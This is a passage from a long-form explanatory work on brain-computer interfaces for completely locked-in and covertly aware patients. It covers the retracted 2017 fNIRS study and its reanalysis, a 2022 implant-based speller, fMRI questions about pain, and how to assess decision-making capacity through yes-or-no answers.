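The answers about quality of life attracted the most attention. Patients F, G and B repeatedly answered "yes" to statements about it, and Chaudhary and colleagues took this as a sign that the patients had a positive attitude to their situation and to life in general. PsyPost's *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* (2017), which carries the publisher's press release, says that all four patients answered "yes" when asked whether they were happy. The paper, however, states that Patient W was asked no open questions, because her accuracy was low and the researchers supposed she was in a difficult emotional state.

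These answers mattered a great deal because someone with ALS who is deciding about a ventilator would want to know whether completely locked-in people are content. On the PLOS blog, Birbaumer hoped that "more patients will decide for life when breathing becomes difficult".

The answers were too weak to support the conclusions drawn from them, even before anyone questioned the data. To check that a patient's answers were consistent, the researchers compared the response to "I love to live" with the response to "I rarely feel sad". A contented patient would answer "yes" to both, but a decoder that always returned "yes" would produce the same result. "I am often sad" would have been a better second statement, because a contented patient would answer "no" to it.

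The researchers also thought they could be certain enough of an answer if it came out the same way seven times out of ten, as long as they kept asking over a long period. A coin tossed ten times lands on the same side at least seven times in 34% of cases. They held only two open-question sessions, totaling 40 statements, with each of the three patients, so they had little room to repeat many different statements.

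### What Spüler recomputed

Martin Spüler, a computer scientist then at the same university, reanalyzed the recordings the group had published with its paper. The files contained the processed blood-oxygen signal from all 20 channels, sorted into "yes" and "no" trials, though some sessions were missing.

He first examined the claim that blood oxygen differed between "yes" and "no". The claim relied on a t-test, which compares the size of a difference with how much the measurements vary. The original team told him that they had averaged the signal over all trials and then over all sessions. That left one "yes" average and one "no" average per channel, and the test treated the 20 channels as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

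The signals in the fNIRS channels rose and fell largely together, so counting each channel as separate evidence could make a chance difference look like strong evidence. Similarly, if someone compared Mondays with Tuesdays using 20 thermometers in one room, and the few Mondays sampled happened to be slightly warmer, all 20 thermometers would show the difference. A test that counted each thermometer separately would find overwhelming evidence from only a few days of measurements. Averaging over sessions also removed the variation needed to tell whether the difference between "yes" and "no" recurred from one session to the next.

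Spüler therefore averaged over channels first and kept the sessions separate. This left the average curves for "yes" and "no" unchanged, but the difference between them was no longer significant for any patient. The original test had also failed the label-shuffling check described earlier.

Averaging over channels can hide a response in one small area, because the response is averaged with 19 channels that show none. Spüler acknowledged this and also analyzed each channel separately, but again found no difference.

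He then trained a new decoder for each patient and day, using ten-fold cross-validation and balancing the training data so that the decoders couldn't gain by favoring one answer. Their average accuracy was 49.4%, and accuracy was not significantly better than guessing on any of the 42 days.

The original paper omitted some of the decoder's settings, so Spüler could only build a similar one. He could identify the mistake in the t-test but could only speculate about how the group had obtained accuracies above 70%. Leaving out the weaker sessions only partly explains those accuracies. Still, his reanalysis shows that standard methods cannot find a difference between "yes" and "no" in the published recordings, and a claim of communication requires at least a detectable difference.

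### The group's reply

Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019), in *Response to* "Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state", rejected the criticism and called Spüler's claim of no difference "unfounded". They objected that averaging over channels would have produced a single curve, whereas they had shown 20. They also added an analysis with a general linear model, which fits a predicted response curve to the signal.

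Chaudhary and colleagues' objection to averaging has some merit, but it doesn't apply to Spüler's channel-by-channel analysis. It also doesn't explain why their own test found a difference between "yes" and "no" after Spüler had shuffled the labels.

In *Thought-based interaction*, a separate commentary in the same journal, Scherer (2019) argued that two analyses of the same data could disagree this much only for methodological reasons. He pointed to confirmation bias and to missing details that make an analysis hard to repeat.

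### Misconduct and retraction

Spüler had also alleged scientific misconduct in April 2018, a year before his commentary appeared. Two institutions investigated. In June 2019, the University of Tübingen found that both Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed misconduct. According to the magazine Discover, the university's commission criticized selective and missing data, undisclosed computer scripts, and possible distortion of the results through incorrect analysis.

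The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, announced its decision in September 2019. DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* sets out three misrepresentations in the 2017 paper and a related paper from 2019:

- The researchers had not filmed all of the patients' examinations, although the 2017 paper stated that they had videotaped every session.
- They had analyzed individual patients' data only in summary form, which gave an impression of more depth than the data had.
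- They had left out a good deal of data from all the patients without making this clear enough. The 2017 paper had assured readers that its authors eliminated no sessions from the analysis.

The DFG also found a misrepresentation in the data sets published in 2019. It barred Birbaumer for five years, and Chaudhary for three, from applying for its grants or reviewing for it. It demanded that Birbaumer repay grant money directly related to the two papers, and asked both researchers to retract them.

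The journal published *Expression of Concern* (2019) and then retracted the paper in December. The notice, *Retraction* (2019), gives the two findings of misconduct as the reason. On the same day, the editors retracted the group's reply to Spüler in a separate notice, also titled *Retraction* (2019). The group declined to sign either notice, stood by its data and conclusions, and said it would challenge the findings in court.

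Birbaumer sued the DFG in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2022 after a hearing before the Regional Court of Bonn. Under the settlement, the sanctions against him would end on January 1, 2023, more than a year and a half early. In return, he agreed that the DFG had conducted its proceedings properly. The court made no final finding on the allegations, and both sides kept their opinions. While the settlement was pending, Birbaumer told the news site STAT that "we won the case" and that the retraction would have to be lifted. The DFG replied that this was untrue in several respects.

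These official findings concern how the researchers handled and described their data. The DFG expressly took no position on whether completely locked-in patients can communicate through fNIRS, and the editors noted that the committees had not commented on the method behind the results. Neither the misconduct findings nor the settlement therefore shows whether the method works. The scientific case against the 2017 result comes from the reanalysis. Spüler also doubts a 2014 report on a single patient, because it used the same approach with Patient F.

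Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary (2018) had already built on the claim in *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems*, which describes a way to guess a patient's statement from yes-or-no answers that were only 70% accurate. Without the 2017 result, there is no good reason to think these patients could answer even that accurately.

### Claims from EEG

Two other groups reported answers from completely locked-in patients around the same time. In *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients* (2017), Guger, Spataro and colleagues tested three such patients with vibrators on the body, a method they later tried with vegetative patients. Spüler objected that ten trials were too few to establish communication.

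A Japanese study is harder to dismiss. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months as they controlled a system by attending to flickering green and blue lights. One of them became completely locked-in during the study but still operated the system with high accuracy and answered yes-or-no questions. Spüler's commentary, which concludes that no sound evidence of such communication exists, does not discuss this study.

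This patient had learned the system before losing all movement, which may have helped. But the 2017 paper mentions an earlier patient, with electrodes on the surface of the brain, who could no longer communicate after becoming completely locked-in. One case of each outcome is not enough to show which is more typical.

### A tone that follows the brain

The strongest evidence so far comes from a German man born in 1985, described in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). He communicated first with an eye tracker, then with a paper letter chart that his family devised, and then with a system that measured the electrical signals of his eye movements. He last used that system successfully in February 2019. He had already agreed to brain surgery by moving his eyes, and a family judge visited him before giving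 permission.

In March 2019, surgeons placed two small grids of 64 electrodes each in his left motor cortex, one in the area for hand movement and one in the supplementary motor area. Each electrode could pick up the electrical pulses of nearby nerve cells.

For nearly three months, the patient could not communicate through the implant. The researchers asked questions with known answers and told him to respond with the eye movements he had used before, but they could not tell "yes" from "no" in the recordings. They also asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, and found no consistent response. The cells did react reliably when someone else moved his fingers, so the electrodes were evidently recording neural activity.

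On day 86 the team stopped looking for a natural signal and had him try to produce one. A computer turned the firing rate of selected cells into a tone that rose as they fired faster. He heard a target tone, tried to match it, and first succeeded twelve days later. Holding the tone high then meant "yes" and holding it low meant "no". If he reached neither range in time, the computer recorded no decision rather than a "no".

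In the practice rounds directly before spelling, 86.6% of 5,700 attempts were correct. The patient's control varied widely even within a day, and the researchers had to recalibrate the system by hand. They used only one to four channels at a time, relying mainly on one electrode in the supplementary motor area and the electrodes around it.

To spell, he listened to a synthetic voice reading out groups of letters and answered "yes" to the right group, then did the same for the letter. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* explains that he had to make each selection twice, the second time as confirmation, which reduced the effect of a mistaken "yes". But if the computer reads 87% of his intended "yes" answers correctly and the errors are independent, it reads all four answers needed for a letter correctly only 57% of the time.

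He averaged about one letter a minute, or 5.2 bits per minute. At that speed, a request for a beer, "und jetwzt ein bier", took about 18 minutes, as it has 19 characters including the stray "w" and the spaces. The rate is about 26 times that of a flawless five-minute scan, but it covers only the sessions that produced something readable.

The researchers held sessions on 135 days over the reported period of about a year. On 28 of those days, the patient did not control the tone well enough to try spelling. He tried on the other 107, and what he spelled was intelligible on 44 of them (41%).

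### What he spelled

On his second day of free spelling, the patient thanked "Niels and his birbaumer", presumably meaning Birbaumer and his team. Many of his later messages were about his care. He wanted his head higher when visitors came, more gel on his eyes, and "no shirts but socks" at night. He asked for goulash soup through his feeding tube and to listen to an album by the band Tool at high volume. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and asked whether he would like to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. He gave the researchers technical advice in English because two of them were not native German speakers.

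The 2017 study was based on the theory that completely locked-in patients lose the ability to control such a system deliberately. Chaudhary and colleagues wrote at the time that a single completely locked-in patient who learned to do so would disprove the theory. By that standard, this man disproved it, provided that he was completely locked-in and that the sentences were his.

### How far to trust the sentences

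Three of the study's authors judged whether each message was intelligible, and family members or experimenters decided what misspelled and incomplete words meant. Some messages needed a lot of interpretation. The researchers took "dekubitus po er soll arme maximal" (roughly, "bedsore bottom he should arms maximal") to mention a bedsore and ask an aide to move his arms. Outside raters who did not know what was happening in the room that day would have been a better check.

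This weakness matters for short fragments but much less for whole sentences. If the speller's 30 options were all equally likely, four random selections would spell a particular four-letter word once in 810,000 tries. Even a reader who generously corrects misspellings couldn't turn random letters into a request for a particular film on a particular streaming service.

The case of Rom Houben, whose facilitator turned out to be the one typing, raises the question of whether someone else was producing this patient's words. Here a computer converted firing rates into choices, and nobody guided his hand. On the first three days with the speller, he correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's. The experimenters chose the channels and thresholds, but they did this before he started to spell, by having him match tones.

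The study's first author, Chaudhary, and its last, Birbaumer, had both been sanctioned for how they handled data on similar patients. This time they worked with a larger team that included the Wyss Center in Geneva, and they published the firing rates and the computer's logs, so outsiders can retrace the steps from brain signal to letter. Publishing these records is much more reassuring than offering to provide videos on request.

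Whether he was completely locked-in is less certain. Chaudhary and colleagues note that the term has no accepted clinical definition and that in practice doctors apply it once communication stops. When they reanalyzed his eye signals, they found that his movements for "yes" and "no" still differed slightly after he could no longer use the eye-based system. The difference emerged only over tens of trials and was not reliable from one session to the next. They concede that more sensitive measurements might show the diagnosis to be wrong. This hardly matters to his family, who had no other way to reach him, but it does matter for the theory that such control ends when all voluntary movement is lost, because he may have kept a little voluntary movement.

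The study's greatest limitation is that it involved one patient. The Wyss Center's *Completely locked-in man uses brain-computer interface to communicate* announced that the results showed communication is possible "with people who are completely locked-in because of ALS", but they showed this in only one person. He was in his thirties, a scan had found no brain shrinkage, and he received the implant within weeks of losing his last means of communication. An older patient who has spent years without any contact, like Patient F, may do much worse.

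### Faster implants in people who can still move

Implants for people with less severe paralysis have advanced quickly. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, from 2024, describes a man in his forties with ALS whose speech was very hard to understand. A computer used signals from 256 electrodes in his brain to convert his attempts to speak into text, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It was still 97.5% accurate more than eight months after surgery. The 2026 review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes another person with late-stage ALS who used an implant independently at home for about seven years.

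Neither result shows what would happen in complete paralysis. The man with the speech implant could still make some sound when he tried to speak, and his attempts gave the computer a strong signal to learn from. The man in the tone study produced no usable signal when he tried to move.

It is unclear why, but a technical fault seems unlikely because his electrodes continued to record from many cells. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the disease may have affected the cells themselves, that the brain may need some feedback from muscles to keep such control, or that his attention and sleep had changed. If the cause is the loss of feedback, an implant might work better if the patient learns to use it while he can still move a little.

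### What a sentence adds to a "yes"

The man spelled every letter by answering "yes" or "no", the same kind of answer used in the rest of this research. On the practice rounds, about one answer in eight came out wrong. A single "yes" from him to an important question would therefore be fairly uncertain, but readers could correct a misspelled sentence, as with "TOPFUN".

An intelligible sentence also shows that the channel was working that day, without a separate round of known-answer questions.

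He could also raise things that nobody had thought to ask about. For example, he told everyone to use more gel. A caregiver with a list of yes-or-no questions might have asked whether his eyes hurt, but probably not whether he wanted more gel. When the speller annoyed him, he asked the researchers to turn on word recognition.

The sentences also reveal more about his mind. On day 462 he wrote that his biggest wish was a new bed and to go to a barbecue the next day. To write that, he had to know about a plan, keep track of when it would happen and want to be included. A "yes" to "I love to live" shows none of this, even if the computer reads it correctly. The barbecue sentence doesn't show whether he was happy either, but it gives his family something specific they can do for him.

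Spelling results can mislead because people remember the days when the output was readable. On 63 days the patient tried to spell and produced nothing intelligible. He may have been tired or distracted, or he may have known exactly what he wanted to say but been unable to control the tone.

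## Asking patients whether they are in pain

In 2010, Monti and colleagues suggested asking patients who can answer only "yes" or "no" whether they are in pain, the first practical question that researchers proposed for them. Scientific American reported that year that Owen's team planned to move on to questions whose answers could not be verified, and gave pain as the example because it so often troubles families and hospital staff.

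Asking about pain was a sensible place to start because the answer matters immediately and doctors can usually help if the patient answers "yes". The question is also short and concerns only the present. WBUR's *When The Vegetative Patient May Be Able To Communicate* (2012) calls it much simpler than "do you want to die?".

Behavior is a poor guide to pain in these patients. A vegetative patient may grimace, groan or cry by reflex, so these reactions don't prove that he is in pain, and a patient who is in pain may be unable to show it.

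Kate Bainbridge, an English schoolteacher, experienced this. Doctors diagnosed her as vegetative after an infection inflamed her brain, but she later recovered enough to describe that time. "They said I could not feel pain," she told the science writer Roger Highfield. "They were so wrong." *Freeing people caught between life and death* (Highfield, 2018) reports that she sometimes cried out, and the nurses took it for a reflex. She was also constantly thirsty, and terrified when staff suctioned mucus from her lungs without explaining what they were doing. Hers is only one case, and an unusual one because she recovered, but patients who don't recover can't give such an account.

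Whether a covertly aware patient can feel pain is a separate question from whether he is in pain. Graham describes two brain networks involved in pain, one that processes the sensation and one that processes its unpleasantness. Painful stimuli can activate parts of these networks in vegetative patients, but the active parts seem to be disconnected from each other, which makes conscious pain unlikely. Researchers believe that minimally conscious patients do feel pain. Graham infers that covertly aware patients probably can too, because awareness seems to require connections between the parts of these networks. If he is right, their pain could have many causes, including pressure sores, deformed joints, muscle spasms and being washed and dressed. Expecting pain can also make it worse, so a patient who remembers that the morning wash hurts may suffer more from it.

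### Scott Routley's answer

Scott Routley was 26 when his car collided with a police cruiser in Sarnia, Ontario, in December 1999. Bryan Young, his neurologist for more than a decade, diagnosed a vegetative state, and Owen's team at the University of Western Ontario reached the same conclusion in over a dozen assessments. But Routley's parents thought he was communicating with them by raising a thumb or moving his eyes.

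The Maclean's article *Inside a comatose mind* dates his first fMRI scan to February 2012. In the scanner, he correctly identified his own name, the date and his support worker's name. The last answer is the most interesting because he met the support worker only after the accident, so he must have formed a new memory. It is unclear how many of these checks came before the pain question or were done in the same session.

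According to Western News (2017), the question was "Are you in pain?", and the patient was to imagine playing tennis for "no" and walking around his house for "yes", the reverse of the code in the 2010 study. The team read his answer as "no". Maclean's says the question was about physical pain, which would have been clearer, since "pain" alone could include grief.

A BBC crew filmed the team's work with Scott Routley for a *Panorama* program scheduled for November 13, 2012. BBC News' *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* described his answers as the first relevant to their care that an uncommunicative patient with a severe brain injury had given. Bedside examinations after the scans still suggested a vegetative state.

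His mother was not surprised by the answer. Griffin (2017), in *Book Review*, quotes her from Owen's memoir: "I knew he wasn't in pain. If he was, he would have told me!" She may have been right, but her agreement doesn't confirm the scan's result, because she had no way to check whether he was in pain.

Owen recalled that his heart stopped when the team asked Routley whether he was in pain, and that "thankfully, the answer was no". Almost anyone would have hoped for that answer, so it was especially important that whoever read the scan did not know the question. It is unclear whether the team took this precaution.

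### The broadcast and the journals

There is fairly strong evidence that Routley could answer questions at all. Highfield and the magazine *Maclean's* identify him as a patient in Naci and Owen's attention study. He must be the man who had been vegetative for 12 years, so he had answered using two different codes.

The pain answer is much less well documented. A table in a 2013 journal review by Davinia Fernández-Espejo and Owen lists the question as asked once and cites the BBC for the answer. The cited page, BBC News' *Finding a voice for the brain injured*, has a clip of Owen asking the question, but its text doesn't give the reply. So the journal reference leads back to the broadcast, which has no measurements for other researchers to reanalyze.

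Later accounts make the answer sound firmer than this. Graham writes that the patient "repeatedly" said he was not in pain, and counts the pain question among twelve that he answered correctly, although nobody could check that answer. "Repeatedly" might refer to the several periods of imagery that make up one answer. The Independent quotes Owen as saying that his team conversed with Routley on many occasions in the following months, but they may not have asked about pain again. The 2013 table is the better source, since Owen had led the scanning and was one of the table's two authors. Routley died in September 2013.

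Doctors also objected to the program itself. In the British Medical Journal, Lynne Turner-Stokes and colleagues argued that it blurred the distinction between the vegetative and minimally conscious states, as Discover's *A scuffle in the coma ward* reports. The program's makers, Young and Owen replied in *Panorama responds to editorial on fMRI for vegetative and minimally conscious states* (Walsh, Simmonds and colleagues, 2013). They said that the script had explained the difference several times, and objected to critics judging the Canadian patients' diagnoses from a one-hour documentary. The dispute matters more for estimates of how many vegetative patients are aware than for the question of Routley's pain, because a man who can say where he is can presumably also suffer, whatever his diagnosis.

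Routley seems to be the only patient with a disorder of consciousness whose answer about pain has become public. The man with Guillain-Barré syndrome also answered that he was not in pain, but he did not have a disorder of consciousness. The retracted 2017 study presented people with ALS with the statement "You have back pain," but its results can't be relied on. Patients and families in the Columbia study asked for a way to detect pain, but the beeping tone does not yet provide one.

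### What a "no" could mean

The simplest reading of Routley's "no" is that he was not in pain. His other answers make this quite plausible, but the same scan is consistent with several other readings.

A patient who answers "no" when asked in the scanner whether he is in pain may be comfortable only while lying still on his back. During the scan, nobody is stretching his arm or cleaning a wound. A patient whose hip hurts each time a nurse turns him could truthfully answer "no" for the whole session.

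He may have been suffering from something that he wouldn't call pain. Bainbridge's thirst and her fear of the suction tube were among the worst parts of her illness, and she couldn't have reported either by answering "Are you in pain?" Brain damage can also change how people perceive their own bodies. Highfield describes an 81-year-old woman who, after a stroke, did not recognize her right hand as hers until a doctor squirted ice-cold water into her ear. A patient in that condition might deny that his hand hurts because he doesn't think of it as his.

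A patient who is in pain may still answer "no" when asked about it. He may have misheard the question and correctly answered a different one. He may also have understood it and denied his pain, perhaps to spare his mother or because he is afraid that painkillers will make him drowsy.

Finally, the researchers may have misread the signal. In Routley's code, imagining tennis meant "no". If a patient can only imagine playing tennis, like one of the five who responded in the 2010 study, or gets stuck on it, this code will always indicate that he is not in pain. This is less likely to have happened with Routley if some of his correct answers to other questions in the same session were "yes". For a patient who has answered fewer questions, it would be safer to use the more reliable image for "yes, I am in pain".

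### Follow-up questions

No single question can separate all these readings, but a few together can narrow them down:

| Reading of the "no" | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hurts | "Is your body free of pain?" | "Yes", and the same pair of answers on another day |
| Nothing hurts in this position | Ask again just after a nurse has turned the patient or moved a stiff joint | "Yes, I am in pain" after the movement |
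| The patient doesn't call it pain | "Are you thirsty?", "Does anything itch?", "Does your left hand feel wrong?" | "Yes" to one of these, with "no" to pain |
| The patient misheard or misunderstood | "Does anything hurt?" | The answer changes with the wording |
| The signal was misread | Repeat the question, then ask its opposite | The repeated answers disagree, or the patient seems to say "no" to both the question and its opposite |

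The question used as the opposite of "Are you in pain?" needs careful wording. "Is your body free of pain?" works better than "Are you comfortable?", because a patient who is cold or thirsty but not in pain could truthfully answer "no" to both "Are you comfortable?" and "Are you in pain?".

Asking about specific body parts can help a nurse find the source of a patient's pain, but it also produces false alarms. If a team asks about ten body parts in a patient who has no pain, reads each answer with 90% accuracy, and makes independent errors, there is a 65% chance of at least one false "yes". A false "yes" does little harm if it only leads to an examination of that body part, but the risk of error makes such an answer a poor reason to operate.

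After a "yes", doctors can treat the pain and ask again. If they read each answer with 80% accuracy and a painkiller stopped the pain, they would see the answer change from "yes" to "no" 64% of the time. They would also see this change 16% of the time if nothing had changed, because they misread one of the two answers. The change is decent evidence that the drug worked, but they would need to see it more than once. Pain can also fade without treatment. Strong painkillers can make patients too drowsy to produce a readable answer, so a mild painkiller or a change of position would be a better first test.

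Another approach is to ask, "Do you feel better than you did this morning?" To answer, the patient has to remember the morning, which some patients may be able to do. Another Canadian in the BBC program correctly answered that his sister had a daughter, though the girl was born after his accident. But remembering that one has a niece is easier than comparing one's pain now with one's pain that morning.

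With fMRI, asking again after a drug has taken effect would mean keeping the patient in the scanner or bringing him back. Turning or washing a patient in the ward also causes some of the pain that nurses want to ask about. For questions about pain, these are good reasons to develop bedside methods first, even if they can convey only one or two answers.

### Welfare as a guide to what to ask

Known-answer questions test whether communication works, but a patient gains nothing directly from confirming his father's name. Graham and his colleagues have argued since 2015 that the welfare of these patients should be central to the research. *An Ethics of Welfare for Patients Diagnosed as Vegetative With Covert Awareness* starts from the premise that the patients probably have sentient interests. Graham's 2016 thesis, *The Moral Status and Welfare of Patients Diagnosed as Vegetative With Covert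 Awareness*, explains sentience as the capacity for suffering and enjoyment. On this view, anyone with such interests has moral status, so others are obliged to consider that person's welfare. This is hard to do without finding out how the patient is faring, which is a reason to use some of the few available questions to ask about pain and comfort.

Graham's 2021 article adds that healthy people tend to rate life with a severe disability much lower than the people living it do. In a survey of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, 72% said they were happy. That figure can't be applied to covertly aware patients, because people who answer such surveys can communicate and may be doing better than those who don't reply. But it does show how far a stranger's guess could be from what the patient would answer.

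The same article also gives reasons not to make too much of the pain question. Pain is central if well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, but Graham calls the replies about pain and watching hockey only "a small window" into the patient's experience. Other theories define well-being as getting what one wants. Researchers would then have to ask about wishes as well, and Graham concedes that nobody could go through all of a patient's desires by fMRI. A second survey followed 39 people with locked-in syndrome for six years. Those whose health had declined, for example through new chronic pain, did not differ significantly in quality of life from those whose health had not. With so few people the survey could have missed a difference, but a patient's answer about pain is clearly not enough to tell whether their life is miserable or good.

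Pain may not be what a patient most wants to talk about. Owen told Maclean's that patients who recover typically complain that they had no control over little things, such as the lights, or a television that a relative left on hockey for 12 hours. A question like "Do you want the television off?" also concerns the patient's welfare, and acting on a wrong answer does little harm.

Parashkev Nachev, a critic of the 2006 scan, makes the broader objection that mistaken findings of awareness also do moral harm, because they give some families false hope and leave others feeling guilty for having agreed to stop treatment. An unreliable answer about pain could do similar harm. A mother who hears that her son has been in pain for 12 years will not easily forget it, even if the next scan contradicts it. This risk is a strong reason to test the channel first and to tell families how uncertain the answer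 is, but a weaker reason not to ask, since families already worry about pain without any scan.

Deciding what to do after a patient answers "yes" is harder. In the London, Ontario, study, the ethics board does not allow the team to pass a patient's answer about pain to his doctors. The board's concern is reasonable, because the method is unproven and a doctor might give the answer too much weight. But if the team is asking for the sake of the patient's welfare, it is hard to justify keeping the answer from his doctors. The team could at least tell them that he may be in pain and let them examine him.

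Staff can prevent pressure sores, move patients gently and treat likely causes of pain without asking patients whether they hurt. Doing this for everyone would help many more patients than brain imaging could. The questions are most useful for problems this care doesn't resolve, such as pain with no visible cause or a choice between comfort and alertness.

### When to treat without an answer

Overlooking a patient's pain is a much worse mistake than treating pain that isn't there. Unnecessary treatment exposes the patient to side effects, which for strong painkillers include constipation, slowed breathing and drowsiness. Drowsiness is a particular worry because it can hide the few signs of awareness that a patient has. But doctors can stop a drug after a few days, while a patient whose pain they overlook may have it for years without being able to complain.

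If overlooking pain is nine times as harmful as treating it needlessly, treatment does less harm on average whenever the probability of pain is above 10%. This threshold depends on how much harm the treatment itself can do. Turning a patient onto his other side does almost no harm, so even a slight suspicion of pain is enough to justify it, while a high dose of an opioid requires a higher probability of pain.

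A "no" is therefore limited evidence that a patient is not in pain. Suppose a patient has an open pressure sore on his leg, and his doctors think there is an 80% chance that it hurts. By the Bayes calculation described earlier, one "no" from a channel with 80% accuracy lowers that probability to 50%, and it takes three to lower it below 10%. Even three are no help if he doesn't feel that the leg is his, because he will answer "no" every time.

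Doctors should not wait for a patient to answer through a scan before giving pain relief if they can see a likely cause of pain, such as a sore, a fracture or a recent operation, or are about to do a procedure that would normally hurt. Most patients will never have a scan. A scan that shows no response is not a reason to withhold pain relief, and neither is a vegetative diagnosis, because bedside examinations often miss awareness.

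Waiting for an answer makes more sense when there is no visible cause of pain, the patient's condition is stable and the proposed drug would make him less alert. If the answer is "yes", someone should examine him straight away, before booking a second scan to confirm the answer. The cause may be as simple as a twisted catheter or a creased sheet.

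## Whether a patient can decide about treatment through yes and no

A patient who answers "Are you in pain?" gives the doctor information, but answering "Do you give us permission to treat your pain with a narcotic?" is a decision, and the doctor can rely on it only if the patient has decision-making capacity. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* (Weijer, Peterson and colleagues, 2014), a plan for a research program in London, Ontario, draws this distinction. A four-year-old who says "it hurts" gives a doctor good reason to look for the cause, but nobody would let the child decide about surgery. Patients who answer through a scanner may also be able to report how they feel without being able to consent, and it is hard to tell which of them can do both.

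### The four abilities

By the usual standard, a patient has the capacity to decide about treatment if he can understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for his own situation, reason about the options, and express a choice. Appreciation is the easiest of these to overlook. For example, a patient may understand that untreated pneumonia can kill but not believe that he has it.

The standard applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to decide about a painkiller but not about brain surgery. Istace (2022) explains in *Empowering the voiceless* that the law normally presumes that adults have capacity, and doctors investigate only if something suggests otherwise. Doctors presume that vegetative and minimally conscious patients lack capacity, and a representative decides for these patients. A patient who turns out to be able to answer questions therefore has to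 overcome a presumption that other adults normally don't face.

Doctors normally assess capacity by talking with the patient. The best-known guide, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, is a semi-structured interview, and a patient who cannot speak may fail it for that reason alone. In *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity in Patients with Communication Impairments* (2016), Molly Cairncross and colleagues warn that such patients risk "the wrongful loss of autonomy".

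Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and take sensible answers as proof of capacity. *Decision Making Capacity in the ICU* quotes a philosopher who spent weeks in intensive care. She responded appropriately to questions at the time, but later called herself "a psychological mess" who should not have taken part in decisions. The same article cites a study in which clinicians widely overestimated ICU patients' capacity compared with a formal score. A team with only a few yes-or-no answers could easily do the same.

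### Deciding about antibiotics

Istace describes how, in 2022, the philosopher Andrew Peterson and his colleagues proposed adapting the interview. The team would give the patient a very short piece of medical information, called a vignette, and then ask yes-or-no questions about it. Factual questions would test understanding, and hypothetical ones would test reasoning and appreciation. Peterson and his colleagues called the idea speculative and had not tried it.

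Suppose that a man who can answer through brain imaging develops pneumonia. The team tells him that he has an infection in his lungs, that antibiotics will probably cure it, that he could die without them, and that they won't help his paralysis. The questions might then go like this:

| Ability | Questions | Expected answers | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Is the infection in your lungs?" "Will antibiotics cure your paralysis?" | Yes, no | He may have forgotten all this by the time he chooses |
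| Appreciation | "Could you die of this infection?" "Am I talking about another patient?" | Yes, no | He may be repeating what the doctors think without believing it |
| Reasoning | "Are you more likely to recover with antibiotics?" "Would refusing them help you live longer?" | Yes, no | He may base his own choice on something else |
| Choice | "Do you want the antibiotics?" "Would you rather go without them?" | One yes and one no, in either order | He may choose differently tomorrow |

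Closed questions test understanding quite well, because the doctors know the right answers. They can also test whether a choice is stable, if the team asks again on another day. Appreciation is harder to test. A man who answers "no" to "Could you die of this infection?" may be denying his illness, or he may have recovered from pneumonia three times and think the doctors are exaggerating. In a conversation, the doctor would ask him why, but here he can only answer yes or no.

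Reasoning is the hardest to test. The patient can show that he follows an inference the doctors put to him, but not that he used it to make his decision. If he refuses the antibiotics, he may have thought it over and decided he doesn't want more treatment. He may also believe that the drip contains poison, or that he will be sent home if he refuses. The team can suggest reasons one at a time ("Are you refusing because the drip hurts?"), but only reasons that occur to them, and they are unlikely to think of poison. A patient who accepts the antibiotics may be just as confused, but his doctors are less likely to check.

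A decision about a feeding tube would take many more questions. A course of antibiotics is short, while tube feeding can go on for decades, and the patient would need some idea of what those years might be like. He would also need to know that he would die without the tube, that doctors could keep him comfortable as he died, and that after a certain point he could no longer change his mind. Each point needs its own vignette and questions, probably over several sessions.

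Weijer and colleagues planned to try such questions on 20 healthy volunteers, using the method in which people answer by listening for "yes" or "no". They estimated that ten questions about a medical scenario would fit into an hour of scanning. The volunteers would also answer aloud, and a volunteer would succeed if at least nine of the ten scanned answers were correct.

A pass mark of nine out of ten excludes nearly everyone who is guessing, but it can also fail capable patients because of the decoder's mistakes. A fully capable patient who knows every answer will still fail 26% of the time if the team reads each answer with 90% accuracy, and 62% of the time at 80% accuracy. A patient could therefore lose the right to decide because of noise in the recording. The team would need to repeat questions, under rules fixed in advance, before concluding that a wrong answer came from the patient.

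### What the face and the house add

Hampshire and colleagues designed their reasoning test with treatment decisions in mind. They argue that patients should have to show that they can draw logical inferences before anyone asks them about their long-term care. As described earlier, a man with extensive damage to his frontal lobes heard statements about the order of a face and a house, worked out which was in front, and pictured it.

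The problems had four levels of difficulty. "The face precedes the house" is easy, while negatives and passives make a statement harder. The man's scans showed the correct imagery at the first three levels but not at the fourth. A region toward the front right of his brain was also more active during the hardest problems. The 20 healthy volunteers showed a similar effect in the right frontal lobe, which suggests that he was working out the answers.

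Hampshire and colleagues point out that the results make sense, because solving hard problems while failing easy ones would be suspicious. Even among healthy young people in a pilot test, about one in seven did no better than chance on the hardest level.

However, the results for each level are weaker than the result for all the problems together (p < 0.001). The version the man took contained 16 reasoning problems per run, so there were only about four at each level. His success at the third level was only modestly significant (p = 0.03), and a brief lapse of attention could explain his failure at the fourth.

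This is good evidence that one man could hold a sentence in mind, transform it and reach a conclusion that nobody had told him. The puzzles test only part of the reasoning that the capacity standard requires. It didn't matter to him whether the face or the house came first, but someone deciding about treatment has to weigh things that matter to him. A patient could solve every puzzle and still deny that he is ill. The healthy volunteers who failed the hardest puzzles could refuse an operation without anyone questioning their capacity, so it would be unfair to make a patient solve them before letting him decide.

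Hampshire and colleagues suggest using such tests as a second stage, for patients who have already shown that they can imagine things on request. That seems right, as long as doctors treat a pass as useful evidence about one ability and don't read much into a failure.

### Could yes and no ever be enough?

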